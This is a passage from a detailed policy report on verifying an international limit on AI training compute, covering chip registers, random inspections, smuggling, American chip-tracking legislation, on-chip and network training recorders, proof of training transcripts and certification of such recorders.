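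Whether 2,300 checks are enough depends on how much computation the missing chips could do. The table assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, Shavit's figure for an H100, and compares their output with the limit of 10^24 operations in the MIRI draft treaty.

| Missing chips out of 10 million | Checks for a 90 percent chance of finding one | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 operations |
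|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 2,300 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 230,000 | 4 months |

These times assume full speed, and real training would be slower. Even so, a strict limit would require far more checks than a loose one, because a much smaller theft could break it.

The sample also has to be drawn from the whole register. Suppose the 10 million chips sit in 200 data centres of 50,000 each, and all 10,000 missing chips came from one of them. If inspectors visited only 23 centres for convenience and checked 100 chips at each, they would still make 2,300 checks, but they would have only an 11.5 percent chance of visiting the centre with the missing chips. The probability of detecting the theft would fall from 90 percent to below 12 percent. Inspectors would have to visit many more sites, or have owners send the selected chips to a neutral site.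 Shavit considers sending the chips practical because they sit in removable servers, and owners who don't want inspectors in the building may prefer it.

The amount of notice also matters, because an owner with a week's warning could retrieve a missing chip before the inspection. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they check. If they recognised only half, they would need about 4,600 checks instead of 2,300.

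However many checks inspectors make, they will find only registered chips that are missing or altered, never a chip that nobody registered.

Warehouse auditors face a similar problem, so they also pick items off the shelf and look for them in the books. An inspector could pick a rack at random and look up every chip in it, which would expose unregistered chips at a declared site. For chips at a hidden site, the oversight body has to rely on the factory counts, intelligence and whistleblowers.

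### Counting the chips already sold

The register can track new chips from the factory, but it needs an opening inventory of those already in use or storage when the rules begin. That stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If sales had merely stayed at their late-2025 rate of about 4.5 million a quarter, it would be about 38 million by the end of 2026, minus any chips that owners had retired.

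The number of physical chips is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales by dividing revenue among chip models and using reported prices. For the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives about 148,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a range of 113,000 to 191,000. These count as only 47,000 H100-equivalents because the A100 is slower than the H100. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so it takes fewer of them to reach a given total in H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that one of these newer chips, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026.

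The companies' own records would be a much better start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could establish a minimal register. Large buyers also keep many of their chips together. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about a million of the company's Trainium2 chips by January 2026.

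Public information about chip locations is far less complete. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, less than a third of Epoch AI's central estimate for A100 shipments in a single quarter.

#### What smuggling shows about the gaps

An opening inventory is most likely to miss smuggled chips, since their owners have a reason not to declare them. Epoch AI bases its estimate of China's Nvidia chips largely on Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue and does not explicitly model smuggling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion relatively small. Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies makes those assessments look optimistic, although the dies were not finished chips.

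The Huawei case suggests that a sale can look legitimate when it is made. Export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so the orders presumably came through someone else. Buyers of finished chips have also drawn suspicion. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that American officials have accused a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips, of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and even if true, it would not show that any chips were diverted. But such suspicions explain why a register would need to record who controls a buyer as well as the buyer's name.

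A treaty could offer an amnesty to owners who declare smuggled chips by a fixed date. The United States might dislike forgiving breaches of its export controls, but without an amnesty those chips would stay out of the register.

#### How long a first count might take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of chips' owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year, though it says starting one may be quite difficult because nobody centrally tracks the millions of existing chips. A year is plausible for the large sites. Chipmakers could hand over their sales records in the first three months, owners could declare their chips by the sixth month, and inspectors could spend the rest of the year sampling the largest data centres. This schedule is a guess that assumes governments cooperate.

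Reconciling chipmakers' sales records with owners' declarations would take longer. If chipmakers had sold 12 million chips and owners declared 11.5 million, someone would have to trace the other 500,000 through resellers, bankruptcies and scrapyards. That could take another year or two, and some chips would never be found. The missing chips would matter less over time, because Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of those sold in 2026 would be out of use by about 2032.

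### National measures that could seed a register

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, already holds two of the register's fields for licensed exports, because licence applications specify a chip's destination and user. But BIS has limited means of checking that the chip is still at its stated destination. Avellar reports that as of July 2026 the bureau was struggling with a small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Avellar suggests that private auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the checking, but no accreditation system exists yet.

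The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of AI chips after export, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements, and would allow it to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip.

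That record would be the closest thing to a chip register in American law, but it is optional in the March text. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that Congress should make it compulsory because the record could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also criticises the bill's provision for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes chip-tracking requirements for businesses. The requirements were not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. If the final act kept the March deadlines, basic checks would begin by about the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

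Accounts differ on whether the industry considers chip tracking feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

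Even a strong version of the act would cover only part of what a treaty needs. It applies only to exports, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States and chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. China would also see a register that began with American export records as an extension of American export controls. Beijing has already denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

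### Secrecy and the danger of a central list

A complete register would be valuable to competitors. A cloud company's entries would show how much capacity it has at each site and how fast it is growing, and a chipmaker's transfer records would show how much each customer buys. Analysts already publish estimates of these figures, but the actual figures would be much more useful to a rival.

The oversight body could do most of its work without holding the full list. Each state could keep the detailed entries, much as states keep their own accounts of nuclear material and report to the IAEA. The state would give the oversight body the total number of chips and a hash of each entry. Inspectors would pick hashes at random, and the state would reveal only those entries. If the state had altered an entry, its hash would no longer match. With 2,300 checks on 10 million chips, inspectors would read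 about one entry in 4,300. But the oversight body could no longer match every sale in one country with a purchase in another, so false transfers would be harder to spot.

The security objection is more serious. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips would help a thief, a saboteur or an enemy choosing targets. Remote location checks add another danger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive government and military systems, and perhaps disable them.

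Seals, cameras and stock counts avoid that second danger because they need no connection to the chip. They are slower and need more visits, but a government could reasonably insist on them for its most sensitive sites. Listing the largest data centres gives away little because they are already visible from above. Baker also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a list that dozens of governments could read would be more likely to leak than one shared by two, which is another reason to leave the detailed entries with each state.

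Small military sites remain a problem because their locations may be secret and their owners will resist even a random visit. The army could instead send the selected chips to a neutral site, which would prove that it still had them without revealing where it kept them. Exempting military chips would be simpler, but exempting 2 percent of a 10-million-chip register would put 200,000 chips beyond inspection, 20 times as many as were missing in the sampling example.

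## Hardware that records a training run

Once inspectors have picked a chip from the register and found it, they still have to find out what it has been used for. The chip keeps almost no history. Each training step overwrites the numbers from the step before, so a chip used for a forbidden run that ended last week looks the same as one used all month to answer customers' questions. A training recorder has to preserve enough evidence to tell the two apart without exposing the developer's model.

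### One snapshot, from chip to inspector

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days. The model is too large for one chip's memory, so each chip holds a shard, a piece of the model with millions or billions of weights.

In Shavit's design, firmware freezes the chip's work at a random moment, so that the developer can't swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware copies the chip's shard of the weights to ordinary storage, which the developer controls, and computes a hash of the copy. It then stores the hash where the developer can't change it, such as in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to, or on a server that the inspectors trust. If the hash goes to a server, the chip has to wait for confirmation before it resumes work.

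Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days. Over the 30 days, the 10,000 chips would take about 30,000 snapshots, and by chance about 500 chips would take none. The rate is low because the chips train in step, so a pause on one can hold up all the others. Even at this rate, a chip would pause about every 86 seconds somewhere in the run. If each pause lasted a second (an invented figure), the run would lose a little over 1 percent of its time. A run on 100,000 chips would lose more than 10 percent, unless its chips took snapshots less often.

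An inspector later reads the hash and asks the developer for the shard it was computed from. A different shard would not match the hash. The inspector then needs the transcript to find out which model the shard belonged to. At first the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript, so that it cannot change the transcript later without being detected, and the inspector chooses which segments to check. A segment is the training between two checkpoints, which are full copies of the model that the developer saved during the run.

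The developer brings the real data and checkpoints to a trusted cluster, which is a small set of chips that both sides have examined. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. It checks that the material matches the hashes, reruns the chosen segments, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints and the shard from the chip. It reports only a pass or a fail. If the transcript passes, the cluster can also test whether the run followed the rule, for example by adding up the computation it used.

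The rerun won't match the original exactly, because small differences in how hardware rounds numbers make the two runs drift apart. Inspectors therefore have to accept any result within a set distance of the original. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme in which scientists check one another's training runs, measures that distance relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, so the allowance is small for a segment in which they moved little.

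The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between programs. Shavit suggests logging the program too and working out the location afterwards. A more intrusive option is to make developers get their code approved before a chip will run it.

### Proof of training transcript

Rerunning a whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors rerun a random sample of segments. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and 5 percent of them are false, 45 checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false segment and take 4.5 percent as much computation as the training run. If the transcript is divided into 10,000 shorter segments, 45 checks take only 0.45 percent, but the developer has to save ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

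*SciCheck* reduces the number of checkpoints the trainer has to store. After each pass through the training data, the trainer publishes one hash that covers the checkpoints from that pass. A random number generated after that determines which segments will be checked, and the trainer deletes the checkpoints that aren't needed to check them. Developers of large language models often go through most of their data only once, so they would have to do this more than once per pass.

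Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false segment. Checking 45 segments out of 1,000 would find it only 4.5 percent of the time, yet that one segment might be enough to make a forbidden model appear to come from a permitted training run. Inspectors would therefore always rerun the segment closest to the chip's snapshot, along with any segment in which the weights moved suspiciously far. Shavit expects that developers may have to disclose the distances between checkpoints so that inspectors can decide which segments to rerun.

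Shavit uses the term "proof of training transcript" for a procedure that would settle whether a transcript is genuine. It consists of rules for what the developer records and reports, and checks for the inspectors to run. The checks must accept a true transcript almost every time. They must reject any transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from the real ones, unless the forger uses at least *F* of computing time to produce it. The checks may take the inspectors no more than a time *J*. A useful procedure has a small *J* and an *F* large enough to make forgery not worthwhile.

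Nobody has proved that a practical procedure for large training runs meets this definition. Shavit started from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way for developers to show that they had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Shavit's problem is harder, because the forger knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training. The inspectors also hold only one shard, so a forger could invent the rest of the model. Shavit argues that this would help little, since the invented parts would also need a believable training history, but this is an unproven intuition.

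Some precautions would make forgery harder. If every run had to start from weights made by a known random-number generator, a developer couldn't report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the recorder will capture. Inspectors could keep some tests secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists one candidate for such a test, which checks whether a checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly saw most recently.

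#### A recorder in software

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a recorder that needs no new hardware. Their program takes a short fingerprint of the weights at every step of training and reruns about 1 percent of the steps. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training data in amounts large enough to affect the model. They also found that an earlier memorisation test, though fairly fast, could not reliably detect added data.

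In their two-chip tests, recording made training up to 19 percent slower and used up to 11 percent more memory. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1 percent overhead much more easily than 20 percent. The tests were also far smaller than frontier training, which often uses more than 100,000 chips, according to O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

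Liu and Sharma designed the recorder to help researchers trust one another's published results, and its security assumptions suit that purpose. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes the trainer can't forge or alter it. A treaty verifier couldn't assume this about a state. Like any transcript, the recorder's output also omits any runs the trainer chooses not to report.

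#### Proofs without a trusted cluster

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted cluster. It lets a checker confirm mathematically that someone performed a computation correctly, without seeing the inputs. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce one. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. A large training run involves thousands or millions of updates to a model many thousands of times bigger.

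*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) considers some kinds of fine-tuning the natural place to start, because they change only a small add-on and leave the large base model fixed. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang were more optimistic about the largest runs. But they wrote that rules on training computation still depend on developers' own reports, because no technical way to verify training exists.

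### Where to put the recorder

Shavit puts the recorder inside the chip, where it can best observe the training run, but this requires everyone to trust the chip. Later designs move some or all of the recording outside the chip.

| Place | What it records | What inspectors learn | Use with existing chips | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Weights in memory | Hashes, then pass or fail | On some, with new firmware | Designs only |
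| Sealed processor beside the chip | Memory, instructions, network traffic | A signed statement that a rule was kept | Perhaps, by replacing a network card | Designs and a power-measuring prototype |
| Network links | Data sent between chips | Results of rerunning samples | Yes, for simpler versions | Designs; analysis methods unfinished |
| Power supply | Electricity use | Roughly how much the chips computed | Yes | Coarse metering in use |

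#### Inside the chip

Baker and colleagues think that recording inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. It also has the most severe security problems, because the chip's owner or supplier may be the party being inspected. Chips that are too insecure might have to be replaced.

Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 can check that its firmware carries the maker's signature, and it has counters for operations, memory use and power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the counters a low-cost starting point for domestic rules but weak against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari rates both on-chip metering and proof of training as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*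 rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and describes it as probably worth trying even on today's chips.

Confidential computing, which isolates a program and signs a record of what the machine loaded, is closer to commercial use. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are using it to document how developers trained their models. Petrie and Aarne (2025) noted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. They added that the records are hard to falsify but don't stop a developer from running other software that leaves no record.

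#### A sealed processor beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to all the data and instructions that pass in and out. Its design could be public, since it would contain none of the AI chip's trade secrets. The enclosure would at least show signs of any tampering, and a stronger version could respond to tampering by disabling the AI chip.

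In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for long-term research, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result to check the declaration. They suggest that this processor need only keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the whole. It would analyse the declarations on the spot and issue a signed certificate, so inspectors would never see the model or the data.

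Petrie and Aarne estimate that each AI chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to the log, so a run on 100,000 chips would add about a gigabyte a second. The guarantee processors would therefore have to split the analysis between them, and nobody has yet built the software for this.

Replacing the network card in an existing server, which connects it to the rest of the data centre, could perhaps add a guarantee processor. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. Traffic between chips in the same server doesn't pass through the card, though the card may be able to read the chips' memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

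The existing prototype measures an AI chip's power use at high resolution but is far from able to check a training run. Petrie and Aarne proposed a project costing between $10 million and $100 million to build the rest. They think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although nobody knows the cost per chip. Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEGs to be improvised and perhaps not fully trustworthy internationally. Ansari says no published work has addressed how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

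#### Network links and power supplies

Recorders outside the chip suit an inspector who doesn't trust anything the chip reports. One such recorder, a network tap, copies the data that chips send one another. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, the operator commits to a record of its work, and inspectors have random samples of it rerun on isolated computers. If the rerun produces different data from what the tap captured, the record is false. The captured traffic can contain pieces of the model and customers' data, so the isolated computers must not leak it, and developers will worry more about this traffic than they would about a hash.

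Baker and colleagues classify flexHEGs as network taps, which is reasonable for versions that sit in a network card. They think simpler taps could be added to chips already in use, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Showing that a cluster ran only the declared work is still an open research problem.

Power meters reveal much less about the developer's work, but they help inspectors check whether the operator has declared all of it. Inspectors estimate how much a data centre computed from its electricity use, then subtract the work that the operator declared and that reruns confirmed. The remainder should be close to zero. But the estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran, and an operator could claim that its code was inefficient. For a site with 10,000 H100s, a 10 percent uncertainty could hide the work of 1,000 chips, which at full speed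 would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days.

### Reinforcement learning

Committing to the training data in advance works when a model learns from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts are the training data, so the data don't exist until the model produces them. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this case.

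A developer could still commit to the starting model, the tasks and the scoring program, and then log each batch of attempts before training on it. Inspectors would have to check that the update followed from the batch and that the model produced the batch. The second check is harder, because a tiny difference in rounding can change one word of an attempt and therefore everything after it. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation.

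A chip that generates attempts also looks much like one that serves customers when seen from outside. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, suggests recomputing the outputs that leave the chips, so that less than 0.01 percent of the traffic could carry anything hidden. The author argues that this would stop developers from secretly moving attempts to where training happens, and guesses that they would need at least a year to invent training methods that work under such limits, unless AI speeds up the research.

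*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes a way to show that a data centre is doing no frontier training. It defines a property, compartmentalization, that work for customers naturally has and that frontier training, the paper argues, cannot have. A company could then prove that a site only serves customers without revealing the work it does for them. Reinforcement learning would be a hard case for this method because much of its computation consists of running the model, as work for customers does.

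### Scientific computing

AI chips also run climate models and simulate molecules. These jobs have no model weights, so a weight snapshot would capture meaningless numbers. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise such jobs. Until someone finds one, Shavit would exempt some chips from recording and press owners to reduce the number of exempt chips over time. The guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring.

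Software can often distinguish the two kinds of work from power, memory and network use. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises training as something else. Classifiers would also flag some honest users. If one wrongly flagged 5 percent of 10,000 scientific jobs a month, inspectors would have 500 false alarms to investigate. Power readings alone would do worse, and Ansari found no published study of how often they raise false alarms.

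Inspectors who rerun samples don't need to classify computing jobs, because they can rerun part of a climate model as well as part of a training run. Universities might accept this, but laboratories that simulate nuclear weapons almost certainly would not. Those laboratories would probably need exempt chips at known sites with no fast connection to other clusters.

### Runs split over many sites

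Splitting a training run across many sites makes little difference to recorders inside registered chips. It is more of a problem for recorders outside the chip, because a tap at one site captures only that site's share of the work. Newer training methods also need little communication between sites. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

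Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a count of operations to the data that chips send each other. Each message lists every chip that contributed, with a separate count for each, so that no operation is counted twice. Double counting could happen if each chip just added the incoming total to its own. For example, one chip might perform 2,000 operations and send the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. The first chip would add that to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations, although the two performed only 3,000. A list for a million chips is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange. The method might miss some work in reinforcement learning, such as failed attempts that a chip never sends on.

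The list also fails if data come from a chip without a recorder, because a developer could pass off a half-trained model as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts of unexplained data and require an audit or a delay for the rest. They calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months if each run could use at most 10^26 and had to wait three months before building on an earlier one. An honest company that wanted to train on last week's customer conversations would also have to show an auditor where they came from or wait until they were three months old.

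## What certifying a recorder means

A recorder's log is useful as evidence only if people who distrust the chip's owner can trust the recorder. Certification is a formal finding that a recorder meets a published standard. In practice, it requires separate findings on the design, the production line, each delivered unit and its installation in the data centre.

### A good design in a bad installation

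A recorder on a network card might sign its log with a secret key. Reviewers could study the circuit and firmware, find no way to extract the key, and approve the design. But if the factory then loads the keys into finished cards from an office computer, an employee could copy them. Anyone with the copied keys could forge a log, even though every card would match the approved design.

Suppose the factory closes that gap and its production line passes inspection too, but during shipping someone replaces 20 of 500 cards with lookalikes that skip some snapshots. Another visit to the factory would not reveal the swap.

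Now suppose all 500 cards arrive intact. Technicians install them correctly but also run extra cables between the servers, and the training traffic goes through those cables instead of the cards. The cards' logs are accurate, but they show the servers as almost idle.

Commercial security certificates have similar gaps. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard whose certificates more than thirty countries recognise, a laboratory tests a product against security claims written by its maker. Patel (2026), a former evaluator and not the analyst who studied Huawei, points out in *SoK* that the certificate covers only one version of the product in one configuration. Patel also describes how attackers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by making a hole in its casing and attaching a paperclip to the wiring inside.

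The American standards agency, NIST, helps run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. According to NIST's *Caveats*, some modules count as validated only if the user installs and configures them as specified. That condition is reasonable when the user wants to be secure, but a treaty can't rely on it because the user may be trying to cheat.

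### What the host and the inspector each need

Arms-control engineers use "certification" in a narrower sense. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) covers instruments that one state uses to check another's nuclear warheads. The host, whose site it is, has to be sure that the instrument won't leak secrets or disrupt the site. The paper calls this certification, though "host certification" is clearer here. The inspector has to be sure that the instrument's data are genuine, which the paper calls authentication. PNNL, an American government laboratory, notes that the IAEA uses "authentication" for checking data and "vulnerability assessment" for checking equipment, so negotiators would need to define these words.

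The host of a training recorder fears that the device will send model weights to a foreign intelligence agency or let someone switch off the host's chips. The inspector fears that it will fail to record a forbidden training run. Both must trust the same device, because the inspector would not accept records from one that only the host trusts, and the host would not connect one that only the inspector trusts. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would host recorders at home and inspect the other's, so each would have both fears about the same device.

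Both sides also want to be the last to examine the recorder in private. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and the host also stored it between visits. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that the host's examination is a prime opportunity for tampering.

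MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together and that the host then examine several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for use and takes another home to dismantle. The rest become spares under joint seals. Suppose there are ten copies and the host has doctored five. The chance that the inspector uses a doctored copy but takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. Doctoring any other number would give the host worse odds, provided the inspector can recognise a doctored copy when dismantling it.

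Those odds are uncomfortable for a single instrument but much better for recorders, because a cheat would need many doctored ones and inspectors could dismantle dozens. But MacArthur and colleagues consider only the case where both sides want the agreement to work. They also warn that the custody arrangements can become cumbersome and expensive.

Another approach, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, is for the host to supply the hardware that handles its secret data and the inspector to supply the firmware. A recorder built this way might be a Chinese-made card running American firmware in a Chinese data centre. The Americans would still need to confirm that the card ran their firmware faithfully.

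### From the standard to the withdrawal of a certificate

The oversight body would start with a written standard for what the recorder must log, which attacks it must withstand, and what counts as a pass. Engineers from both sides would then review the recorder's design. MacArthur and colleagues would forbid "black boxes", meaning any part that one side doesn't fully understand. They favour simple, modular designs with few functions and enough documentation for an outsider to build a copy.

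Commercial hardware often fails that test. Patel reports that a product's source of random numbers may be in licensed silicon that the product's maker is unable to document and the silicon's supplier is unwilling to. This would be a serious problem for a recorder, which needs random numbers for its keys and the timing of its snapshots.

Warhead instruments must not keep anything sensitive when the power is off. That rule would need to change for recorders, which have to preserve their logs. Hosts could probably accept stored hashes more easily than stored weights, because hashes reveal almost nothing.

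#### Attacking the recorder

Ordinary laboratory testing compares a product's behaviour with its maker's claims. In Patel's example, the documents list twelve encryption options and the tester finds nine. In adversarial testing, testers would also try to hide a training run from the recorder, extract its key, stop its clock or disturb its power supply. They could also train a small model and check the log against that run. This kind of testing is harder for warhead inspectors, because a realistic test needs kilograms of nuclear material and the host would probably know which test object was in the machine.

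#### Sampling and sealing a lot

Inspectors would next dismantle a random sample of recorders from each production lot. If 1,000 recorders in a lot of 10,000 were doctored, dismantling 44 would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 were doctored, the chance would fall to 36 percent. Even 100 chips could eventually break a strict limit. A flaw in the circuit pattern appears on every chip in the lot, so a few samples are enough if examiners can recognise it. If only a few recorders were swapped, catching them would require a quick test of every unit, such as comparing its X-ray image and power use with those of a reference copy.

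Units that pass would get tamper-evident seals before shipping, and inspectors would check the seals again after installation.

#### Updates and renewals

Certificates expire because attacks improve. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a standard validation lasts five years. The American Common Criteria scheme reviews its certificates after two years, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*. For products made of several certified layers, the German and Dutch authorities require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). A recorder would have such layers. AI chips last three to six years, so an 18-month rule would mean one to three re-evaluations during a chip's working life.

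Firmware updates cannot wait that long. NIST acknowledges this conflict in its own programme, where users should install security patches promptly but a patch can invalidate the configuration that the laboratory tested. The oversight body would need a fast way to approve small fixes, and a state might try to use it to get a hidden change approved.

#### When someone finds a flaw

Researchers have found critical flaws, such as ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva, in products with high-level certificates. It can be hard to tell which other products share a flaw. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification records, attributes this to unstructured data and unclear links between products. A chip register that listed each recorder's version would make affected recorders much easier to find.

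American federal agencies must stop using a cryptographic module once the programme revokes its validation. Applying the same rule to recorders could immediately shut down a data centre with 50,000 chips, so the oversight body would face strong pressure to leave a flawed certificate in place. A workable rule would set a deadline for the repair and require guards and extra inspections at the site until then.

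### What open designs contribute

A recorder could use a root of trust to protect its key and to prove which firmware it was running. A root of trust is a small circuit that checks that firmware carries an approved signature before letting it run. Open designs are available for this. Google and the nonprofit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, in 2019. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a security block for data-centre processors, in 2022.

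Reviewers in any country can read these designs, which largely answers the objection to black boxes. States could also start from a design that outsiders had already examined for years, instead of reviewing a new one.

But a root of trust does not record training, so engineers would still have to build the recorder and have it reviewed. The rest of the AI chip would remain proprietary, and an open security block can't show what the closed circuits next to it are doing. A published design also doesn't prove what the factory put on the silicon. Examiners need a way to scan a finished chip's layout and check that it matches the design code, which Baker and colleagues list among the main research challenges. They also call for thoroughly vetted open hardware for tamper-proofing and confidential computing, and for chipmakers to adopt it in leading AI chips.

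### How long comparable certification takes

#### Cryptographic modules

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run a programme that validates cryptographic modules against the FIPS 140 standard. Accredited private laboratories test each module, and government reviewers then check the laboratories' reports. The programme has validated over 5,000 modules, of which more than 1,000 are active, but its reviewers have struggled to keep up, according to *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026).

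The review alone has often taken about a year. Slides from a testing laboratory (Lawlor, 2025) showed a queue of 13 to 15 months. Amazon's Nitro card is probably the nearest commercial product to a recorder on a network card, and its security engine went through the programme. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for that engine shows at least 377 days on the public list before the final stage in June 2026, including 301 days in the initial queue. The sec-certs entry for an Intel module shows at least 341 days, 250 of them in the queue.

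The queue has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 has 181 modules and names 173 of them. Only 13 of those named were waiting for a review to begin. Nine had waited about a month or less. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had waited since 2025, possibly because a laboratory has to pay a fee before the review can start. The whole review can still take months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic had submitted a software module on 19 May, and six months later the reviewers' comments were still unresolved.

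The first certificate under a new standard takes longer. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and testing began a year later. The first certificates, for four pieces of Apple software, came in December 2022, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022). That was 39 months after the standard took effect, even though the programme already had laboratories, reviewers and an earlier version of the standard. A programme for recorders would start with none of these and would have to certify hardware.

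#### Common Criteria

A Common Criteria project typically takes a year, including preparation, according to *How long does evaluation take?*, a guide from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF). *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) gives an average of six months to a year. Patel says evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2023) sets deadlines for the laboratory of two months to finish the design work, four and a half to finish testing and six to finish the evaluation. These are counted from when the laboratory has evaluated the maker's security claims, so the total is longer than six months. If the laboratory misses a deadline, the centre removes the product from its public list, but the evaluation can usually continue.

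#### IAEA equipment

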